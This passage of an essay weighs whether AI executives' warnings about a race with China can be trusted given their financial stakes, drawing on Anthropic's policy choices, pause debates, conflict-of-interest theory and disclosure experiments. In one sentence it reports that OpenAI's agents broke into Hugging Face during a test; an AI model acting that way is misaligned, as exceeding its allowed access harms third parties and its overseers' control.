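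Critics can reply that the exclusion also hurt Anthropic's competitors. Chinese AI companies lost access to a good coding tool and to a model they could copy through distillation, the practice Chhabra complained about to the Senate. A company with no opinion about the Chinese Communist Party might still refuse to sell to customers who copy its product.

That explains why Anthropic would cut off rival laboratories. It explains less well why Anthropic would cut off every majority-Chinese-owned company in the world, because most of them don't build AI models. Anthropic might have worried that laboratories would get access through subsidiaries or friendly firms, and a simple rule is easier to enforce. Two months after winning its Pentagon award, it may also have hoped for goodwill in Washington, but if so, it got very little.

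Turning away these customers is the best evidence among Anthropic's sacrifices that its leaders mean what they say about China. It still supports only part of the race argument, since someone who wants AI development halted might turn away the same customers if they ran a software company.

### Gulf money and the pledge to pause

Amodei was less willing to give up investment from the Gulf. WIRED reported that he told staff in a leaked July 2025 memo that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign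 wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September, the same month the company cut off its Chinese-owned customers.

Amodei distinguished between taking money from autocrats and giving them computing power. He still opposed putting very large AI data centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or influence over democracies. He said a purely financial investor would have no such control, but conceded that the hope of further investment might give these governments some soft power over the company. The distinction is reasonable, but it also helps the company justify taking their money.

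The four tests can also be applied to a decision that makes the speaker money. The gain was real and Amodei foresaw it, the embarrassment was small by comparison, and the decision bore directly on his view of autocrats. But a cynic would have taken the money, and so would a sincere believer in the entente strategy who thought Anthropic had to stay ahead. The memo is therefore weak evidence of whether he believes in the race, and better evidence of what he does when his dislike of dictators conflicts with Anthropic's ability to compete.

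Anthropic's change to its safety rules weakens its case more. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

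The old pledge committed Anthropic to accept a large cost later, and the company weakened it as its models came closer to the point where it might have had to bear that cost. This matters for the race argument because the pledge was one of the few commitments that would have made it harder for a leading company to break its promise of caution. A sincere company could still have made the change if it thought pausing alone would only hand the lead to someone more reckless.

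People who are very worried about AI disagree about whether a safety-minded company should stop AI development on its own. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against doing so regardless of what others will do. If governments can't agree on a global pause, Alexander wants such companies to get as far ahead as possible, stop together when they are close to superintelligence, and use all the time their lead gives them for alignment research. That plan depends on the companies keeping their word when doing so is most expensive.

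Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could stop its research into more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else followed. He concedes that companies would find it hard to decide when to resume, because the evidence about what their rivals were doing would be ambiguous. But such a pause would cost much less than giving up for good, so concern about competitors doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic hasn't tried one.

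### A call to slow down before a flotation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He published the essay on 12 September, about nine weeks before Anthropic set its share price. He had become alarmed because AI was starting to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that July. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

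The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with the rest of the world, including authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access even if other companies did not, but it did not commit to slowing down alone.

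Amodei still wanted America and its allies to stay ahead of China during a slowdown, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times saw this as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

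According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei's competitors Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace, while David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf's main objection was to letting the industry police itself, which would apply even if Amodei's fears were genuine.

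The essay had cost Amodei little by then, and an agreed slowdown and a reputation for caution might both benefit Anthropic. But he returned to the subject on 30 November, less than two weeks after the flotation. He had no obvious reason to do so if the essay was only marketing for it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build and govern it. He asked for a law that would require government-licensed testing and let the government block dangerous models, both before release and inside the companies. He also wanted companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei still had his shares to protect, but if he had wanted only to calm his new shareholders, he probably would not have asked Congress to let the government shut down his main product.

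Amodei also conceded in his essay that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back, according to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone using China as an excuse to keep building would want the public to think the lead was too thin to risk. Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice.

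Amodei has also promised to try a 14-day waiting period at Anthropic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, an outside group that forecasts AI development, uses a model to estimate the effect. Applying the rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The group says these numbers are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the 14-day wait would cost Anthropic some money, but not much.

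People who want development to stop thought Amodei had asked for too little. In the second essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland and his colleagues would instead pause AI research first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so America can't solve the problem by slowing down alone.

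Other critics doubted the premise about China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small lead in AI models would give China military domination when America would still have its other strengths. He also asks why anyone should assume that America would control an AI powerful enough to make those strengths irrelevant. Amodei can sincerely believe that a small lead would bring domination without having explained how, and Bauschard's second question is very close to MIRI's argument.

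### People who left

Anthropic's sacrifices are hard to interpret because a company can have many reasons for a decision, but an employee's motives for giving up shares are usually clearer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, so he kept them.

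Kokotajlo didn't lose all the money in the end, but he expected to when he made his decision. A loss that someone expects but avoids is better evidence of belief than one they didn't foresee. He later gained a public reputation and founded the AI Futures Project, but giving up most of his savings in the hope of that would have been reckless.

His sacrifice had to do with OpenAI's conduct and his freedom to discuss it, and only indirectly with China. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to build superintelligence, Lifland and others at his organisation would have America resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". So concern about China winning isn't confined to people with shares in AI companies that are still racing. The group differs from Amodei mostly in that it would stop and negotiate first.

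Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, and NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep his shares. The flotation was only weeks away, so he must have known that waiting might be worth a lot of money. It isn't clear how much he lost, and he might have found another well-paid job. He can't have resigned to please his employer, since he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

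The race Coxon described was between two American companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that on the same day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he thinks Anthropic's conduct is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about whether China would stop if America did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He stayed at the company and so gave up no shares, though few employers would want an employee to say this publicly before a flotation.

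Most dissent inside the companies puts less of the speaker's money at risk. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Signing may have taken some courage for the earliest signatories, but it was unlikely to get anyone fired.

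Costly resignations will also come mostly from opponents of the race. An employee who thinks America must win has no reason to leave a company that is trying to win, and so may never face a choice that would show whether the belief is sincere. It would be unfair to conclude from Coxon's resignation that the colleagues who stayed did so for the money, or to demand a matching sacrifice from people whose beliefs happen to align with their financial interests.

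The same caution applies to halt advocates. A MIRI researcher who turned down a job at an AI company would have given up a great deal of money, and that choice would be direct evidence that they believe nobody should build superhuman AI. But one who never had such an offer has given up nothing comparable, and may have found a good job at MIRI and friends who share the same fears.

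## What a speaker's interest says about the truth of the claim

Sacrifices like Kokotajlo's and Coxon's are evidence of what a person believes, but people can be right or wrong about China whether or not they are sincere. Critics of the insiders therefore still have to explain why a financial interest is a reason to doubt the claim itself. The explanation depends on whether the speaker is offering an argument or testimony.

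Listeners can examine the reasons given in an argument such as Aschenbrenner's comparison with arms control, which would be just as good if its author had no investments. With testimony, listeners have to take the speaker's word. If the head of an AI company says his unreleased models are improving faster than the public realises, almost nobody outside the company can check, so it matters a great deal whether he is honest and whether he is fooling himself.

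### Lewis and Walton

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from, and people often commit it by attacking the speaker's motives. *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) describes the "circumstantial" ad hominem, which alleges that someone's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. Logic textbooks typically call such an allegation irrelevant to whether the position is right.

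The writer C. S. Lewis thought the habit of explaining why someone holds a view, instead of showing that it is wrong, was so common that in 1941 he named it Bulverism. The name comes from its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father make a correct point about triangles and his mother reply that he said so only because he was a man. In another of Lewis's examples, someone calculates that he has a large bank balance. A critic who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum to find out. The wish may help to explain the mistake if the sum is wrong, but it doesn't matter if the sum is right.

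By Lewis's standard, a critic who says that Amodei fears Beijing because he owns $20 billion of Anthropic has not yet addressed whether that fear is justified. Lewis also saw that both sides can argue this way. Someone who wants to ignore Yudkowsky can point out that he has a book to sell, and both sides can then avoid discussing AI.

His example is a little too convenient, because anyone with the bank statements can redo the sum. There is no comparable way to check whether two years would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgment, so the speaker's motives are part of the evidence.

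The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career on this distinction. Scientific American summarises his view that fallacies such as the ad hominem are corruptions of good arguments, and that criticism of a person's character is legitimate when it bears on the point at issue. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) lists two questions from his work with colleagues that a listener should ask about any such attack: how the allegation affects the speaker's reliability, and whether that reliability is relevant to the discussion. Amodei's shares in Anthropic clearly affect his reliability. His reliability is relevant when the subject is what Anthropic would do with a lead, but not when it is Chinese electricity.

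In *One-Sided Arguments*, Walton defines bias as one-sided advocacy and says there is often nothing wrong with it. It deserves criticism only when people are supposed to be having a balanced exchange. Verheij's review of the book describes this as part of a broader theory in which whether an argument is good depends partly on the kind of conversation it is used in.

On Walton's account, it would be silly to complain that a super PAC's advertisement is biased. A company's witness before the Senate is also an advocate, and the senators know it, although it is fair to criticise them if they invite advocates for only one side. Eric Schmidt's commission was different because Congress set it up to give balanced advice. *Machines of Loving Grace* falls in between. Amodei presents the entente strategy as his current guess, so readers can reasonably expect him to answer the best objections.

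#### Signs of bias in the argument itself

A critic can also look for bias without knowing anything about the speaker's finances. *Detecting Bias* (Walton, 2012) explains how to find signs of it in what people say, especially a pattern that persists across many arguments. One such pattern is applying a principle only when it suits the speaker.

Scott Alexander looks for this pattern in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He estimates that the safety rules under discussion when he wrote would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, whereas large chip sales to China could cut America's advantage in new computing power from about thirtyfold to less than twofold. Yet some people who warn that safety rules would lose America the race also support the chip sales. Some of them argue that a shortage of chips only makes Chinese engineers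 more efficient. Alexander says they promptly lose interest in this theory when he asks whether America should adopt very strict safety rules to make its own engineers more efficient.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, disputes the 1 per cent figure. It argues that Facebook's legal department is about 2.5 per cent of the staff but slows the company down by much more than that. It also concedes that there is a lot of motivated reasoning about chip sales. Even so, inconsistency is only a sign of bias, and it doesn't show which of someone's two positions is wrong.

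People seem to make the charge readily. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which Barnes and colleagues tested how well various personal attacks discredited scientific findings. Allegations of past misconduct and conflicts of interest were particularly effective. The charge may appeal partly because it lets listeners avoid thinking about a conclusion they dislike. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious biases can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

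### Claims outsiders can check

The case for a race combines claims of both kinds, and race advocates often put them in the same paragraph.

| Claim | Can outsiders check it? | How much depends on the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| China is adding electricity capacity much faster than America | Yes, from energy statistics | Almost nothing |
| American companies have more and better chips | Mostly, though smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain | A little |
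| American models are ahead | Yes for released models, which anyone can test; no for unreleased ones | Some |
| Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first | Partly, from its plans and spending | Some |
| Superintelligence will arrive within a few years | They can check the trends behind a forecast, but not the forecast | A lot |
| A two-year lead would be enough to make it safe | No | Nearly everything |
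| The leading company would use its lead for caution | Not until it has to choose | Nearly everything |

The most impressive numbers are near the top of the table, and they support only the modest conclusion that China could be a serious competitor. To conclude that America should build superintelligence quickly, an advocate also needs the claims at the bottom. A reader who has verified Aschenbrenner's figures on power stations may well trust his views on alignment too, though the figures have no bearing on them.

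Ignoring insiders on the claims at the bottom would be a mistake, because they have used models that nobody else has seen and know how their own safety research is going. Their interest is greatest on the subjects where their knowledge is hardest to replace, so a listener needs some way to give their word less weight without dismissing it.

### The likelihood ratio

A statement is evidence for a claim if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. If the ratio is 1, the statement is not evidence for or against the claim.

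Suppose a senator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American leaders within a year. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the method. A professor with no stake in the answer would have a 90 per cent chance of predicting the overtaking if it were going to happen, and a 30 per cent chance if it were not, since professors make mistakes. An executive whose company gains from the fear of China would have a 95 per cent chance of predicting it if it were going to happen, and an 80 per cent chance if it were not.

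To update, the senator converts the 40 per cent into odds by dividing the chance that the claim is true by the chance that it is false, which gives 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The senator then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds, and divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to get a probability.

| Who says it | If true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Senator's new probability |
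|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with no stake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Executive with a stake | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.44 |

The professor's statement should raise the senator's estimate considerably, and the executive's should still raise it slightly. A senator who concludes from the executive's shares that China must be far behind has made Bulver's mistake. Learning about the financial interest should move the estimate back towards the original 40 per cent. Going below that would be justified only if the executive were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true, which would be an unusual bias.

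The answer is sensitive to the guess of 0.8. If the executive would make the claim only half the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.9 and the senator's probability rises to 0.56. The experiments on motivated belief found fairly small shifts, which is a reason not to assume a high figure for someone who reached a view independently and later acquired a stake. But a company chooses a spokesman because he will make its case, so for him 0.8 may even be too low.

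An old statement can be better evidence than a new one from the same person. Chhabra's work on export controls in the Biden administration, before he had an AI company to represent, is better evidence of the controls' merits than his testimony for Anthropic. When a speaker gives reasons that the senator's staff can check, the senator should mostly judge those reasons. Counting the executive's endorsement as additional evidence would give it too much weight.

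#### Ten executives

Ten executives who say the same thing should not be counted as ten independent witnesses. Doing so would multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times and raise the senator's probability that the claim is true from 0.40 to about 0.79, making a strong case out of statements that are each nearly worthless as evidence.

That calculation assumes the ten statements are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, one executive making it doesn't make another more likely to do so. If the executives all make the claim because they all own AI shares, the senator could have predicted the other nine statements after hearing the first, and the probability should stay at 0.44. Real executives are somewhere between these extremes, because they have different temperaments and sources but also hire one another's staff and read the same essays.

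Two professors who reached the same view independently would raise the senator's confidence to 0.86, more than the ten executives would even on the generous assumption. Agreement is most informative when the witnesses' interests conflict. Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite things on chip sales, so a fact about Chinese chips that both accepted would be fairly safe to rely on. Their agreement that America is in a race is weaker evidence, because each uses that claim to serve its own interests.

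#### Saying what it costs one to say

Evidence from an interested speaker is much more useful when it goes against his interest. In the example, the executive's statement that China was about to overtake America raised the senator's probability by only four points from 0.40. If he had declined to say it, the probability should have fallen from 0.40 to 0.14, since he would stay quiet with probability 0.05 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false.

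An open denial would be even stronger evidence. Perhaps the executive would deny the claim one time in ten if it were false, but only one time in 500 if it were true, because he would be giving up a useful argument and getting nothing in return. The senator's probability should then fall to about 0.01. If a professor would make the same denial half the time if the claim were false and one time in 20 if it were true, the senator's probability should fall only to 0.06. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because they were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them.

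Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called access to chips his biggest barrier, according to Strange Loop Canon. This is decent evidence that export controls work, because he presumably wants Washington to drop them, and saying they made no difference would have helped his case. Amodei's concession in November 2026 that America has room for reasonable precautions is less clear as evidence. It weakens a fear that has been useful to Anthropic, but he was also arguing for a slower pace at the time, and that argument needed the concession.

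The group around Kokotajlo and Lifland wants AI research to pause, but also says America should not lose to China if negotiations fail. A campaigner who cared only about winning the argument for a pause would have left out the second point.

### The same rule for everyone

If interest lowers the value of testimony, it does so for halt advocates too. Their financial interests are tiny beside those of Anthropic's founders. But Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, says that an interest should generally be measured against what people in the same profession usually earn, and a researcher at MIRI might depend on alarmed donors for an entire salary. Thompson also counts recognition and professional advancement as interests. He says rules usually focus on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts people more.

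Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, and much of his standing depends on that claim. He would probably still make it if it were false. His repeating it in 2026 is therefore little further evidence for someone who already knows his view, and his case has to rest on his reasons. PauseAI quoting MIRI also adds little evidence, because it repeats MIRI's opinion.

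MIRI has also said something that looks contrary to its interest. Its leaders concluded that alignment, the work donors had funded for most of its existence, was close to hopeless with present methods. Saying that its main project wasn't working would normally make it harder to raise money, but the evidence is weaker because MIRI could then raise money for a campaign to halt AI.

Nvidia would call export controls misguided whether or not they were, so its opinion is almost no evidence either way. Its influence may also affect which other opinions people hear. Astral Codex Ten cites a report by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that fear is widespread among policy experts who publish work against Nvidia's interests. If the report is accurate, the published experts are a biased sample even if all of them are honest. It is one person's account of a company he criticises, so it also needs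 checking.

Journalism that criticises race rhetoric has funders too. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of the newsletter Transformer and also funds the Tarbell Center, where the journalist who wrote Transformer's investigative article is in residence. The foundation worries about catastrophic AI risk and might be glad to see race rhetoric discredited. But it also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that the article connects with the Biden administration's policy of containing China. Because the foundation paid for both sides, it is hard to predict the article's conclusions from its funding.

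Alexander belongs to the safety camp, and his conclusion that safety rules won't lose the race is the one that camp would like. China specialists may want to keep their access to Chinese officials and conferences, which would give them a reason to describe Beijing gently, while those in Washington risk their careers if they seem soft on China. Anyone who keeps looking will find an interest behind everyone who knows enough to have an opinion. Knowing those interests still helps in deciding how much weight to give each speaker.

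### Why conflict rules don't ask about motives

Professions that face this problem have mostly stopped trying to determine people's motives. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson set out the standard account in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993. He restated it in 2009, defining a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. In a report published by the National Academies, a committee adopted nearly the same definition and drew on Thompson's earlier work.

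A conflict of interest is the risk that a person's interest will sway their judgment, and it exists whether or not the person gives in to it. Amodei has a conflict of interest when he advises Congress on whether to halt AI development, and he would have one even if he were incorruptible. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is therefore less of an insult than critics and defenders tend to assume.

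Thompson gives two reasons why the rules ignore individual motives. An investigation thorough enough to uncover them would invade people's privacy, and it would usually fail anyway, because professionals have many reasons for what they do and don't always know their own. He also argues against telling outsiders to ignore the finances and judge the decision on its merits, which is close to Lewis's advice to do the sum. Many of the people a decision affects can't judge it, he says, and those who can may find out only after the damage is done. With superintelligence, it could then be too late to undo the damage.

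He treats a conflict as more severe when the interest is larger, the relationship lasts longer, the person has more freedom to decide, a mistake would harm more people, or nobody independent reviews the decision. By these standards, Anthropic's founders have a very severe conflict when they decide how fast to build. Their conflict is milder when one of them writes an essay that anyone can criticise and no government has to follow.

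Institutions can respond to a conflict of interest by requiring disclosure, managing the conflict or excluding the person from the decision. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills uses the example of judges, who are expected to withdraw from cases in which they have an interest, even if no one has shown that they would be unfair.

Recusal works for judges because a court can usually find another judge. It is harder when the person with a conflict of interest knows things that nobody else does. Thompson's medical example is a scientist who discovered a treatment and holds its patent. A hospital might bar her from leading the trial but let her advise on the dose. Congress could treat AI companies similarly, by hearing their evidence about their own models and leaving the judgement about China to people who don't sell AI. It could not have separated those roles with a commission that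 Schmidt chaired.

### Disclosure and the jars of coins

Disclosure is the mildest and most popular remedy. It should let the audience adjust for the speaker's bias, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can leave the audience worse off. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some of them to estimate the value of six jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about a metre away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Before guessing, they read a suggestion from an adviser, another student who had examined the jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30.

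Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Half of the estimators advised by the second group didn't know how their adviser was paid. The other half saw a note explaining it in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
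|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion (true average value $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who saw the note moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had gone up by $4. The advisers earned more and the estimators earned less, although both differences fell slightly short of statistical significance.

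The researchers suggest two reasons for the exaggeration, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines further. Advisers who expect the audience to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel morally permitted to exaggerate because the audience has been warned.

In the coin experiment, students tended to underestimate how much the jars held, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth by accident. That is why a hidden conflict appears to have done no harm. When the researchers measured errors against what unconflicted advisers thought the jars were worth, the average error was $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

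A second experiment, with 261 people, used local house prices, which participants could judge better. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds, and those whose pay was disclosed had to copy out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $236,000 when it was hidden and $255,000 when they had just copied out the disclosure.

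Warnings about a speaker's motives can fail even when the speaker doesn't respond to them by exaggerating. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the size of the American population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some of them read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The warning made no detectable difference, and the students' answers still followed the suggestions.

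This seems to conflict with Barnes's finding that an alleged conflict of interest badly damages credibility, possibly because people respond to an accusation by rejecting the claim, but after a polite disclosure they must work out how to correct a number. People might then be too hard on speakers they already distrust and too easy on the rest.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some laboratory experiments found disclosure harmful, while others suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. They doubt the favourable results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Listeners would find it much harder to adjust for the bias of an AI executive who has talked himself into his views. On the other hand, the students who advised on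 coins were anonymous and, unlike an AI executive, had no reputation to lose.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic were right to disclose their financial interests. But a reader who learns that Aschenbrenner runs an AI fund still has to decide how much to discount his forecast of superintelligence in 2028, and the experiments suggest that most people will discount it by the wrong amount.

### What China is doing

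Evidence about China from outside the AI companies is more useful than trying to correct for their bias. The claim that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence is partly about official policy, and specialists who read Chinese documents can examine that part.

Most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer think Washington has misread Beijing's aims. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 does say China will explore paths to general AI, but in cautious language. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests it thinks of AI as a tool for the whole economy rather than a weapon that one country gets first.

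Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls the Communist Party's view of AI "very instrumental" and says this view has changed little in six years. A serious state project to build AGI would probably require gathering the country's computing power in one place, which the government hasn't done. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are competing hard, but on efficiency, adoption and robotics.

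Some heads of Chinese AI companies do want to build AGI, but they have much less money for it than their American competitors. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its IPO, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach of training ever larger language models, and think general intelligence would need a body.

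Strange Loop Canon finds the claim that China doesn't believe in AGI a little too convenient, and argues that too much depends on it. Liang, who runs one of China's best laboratories, has said he believes in superintelligence. The Chinese government has also long moved enormous sums quickly once it decides that something is strategic, so its present indifference might not last. Official plans are also weak evidence about secret projects, though a project big enough to matter would need many chips, which are scarce in China and fairly hard to hide.

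The specialists' evidence is compatible with much of what Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, since he was predicting a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. It is harder to reconcile with claims that such a sprint is already under way.

Outsiders can also estimate the size of the American lead. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that America had about ten times China's total computing power when he wrote, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years, or half to one full generation of models. He infers the gap between models mainly from the gap in chips. Giving Chinese and American models the same tests is more direct, but it misses whatever the companies haven't released.

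The estimate is also out of date, because it assumed that America would keep its best chips from China, and the American government has since approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued and only about twice as much if America sold China advanced chips freely. The lead therefore depends heavily on American policy. Amodei and Chhabra have been saying roughly the same thing, and although they have an interest in saying it, the projections support them.

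### Whether it is a race at all

Even if the specialists are wrong and China is working as fast as it can to build superintelligence, it doesn't follow that America should do the same. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that many people can hurry towards something when hurrying isn't the best move, even for a selfish player. She imagines a hall full of chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Anyone there who wants to win a prize should do something other than play chess.

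Her other image is of several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Some of the horses may be full of treasure and others full of enemy soldiers. A citizen deciding whether to help pull learns very little from hearing that a neighboring city is pulling too.

Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, since they assume those rivals have too much to gain from winning. Both justifications require that getting there first would actually be valuable. If nobody can control a superintelligence, China's leaders have as much reason to fear one built in China as one built in America, and an agreement becomes more plausible than Aschenbrenner supposed.

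She leaves open whether superintelligence would be beneficial or catastrophic. Amodei thinks careful builders have a good chance of making it beneficial. If he is right, a dictatorship that built it first would be a real danger, and the hurry might be justified. MIRI thinks any superintelligence built with present methods would be catastrophic. They disagree about whether anyone can make superintelligence safe, and how long that would take. Facts about Anthropic's shareholders, MIRI's donors or China won't settle that disagreement.
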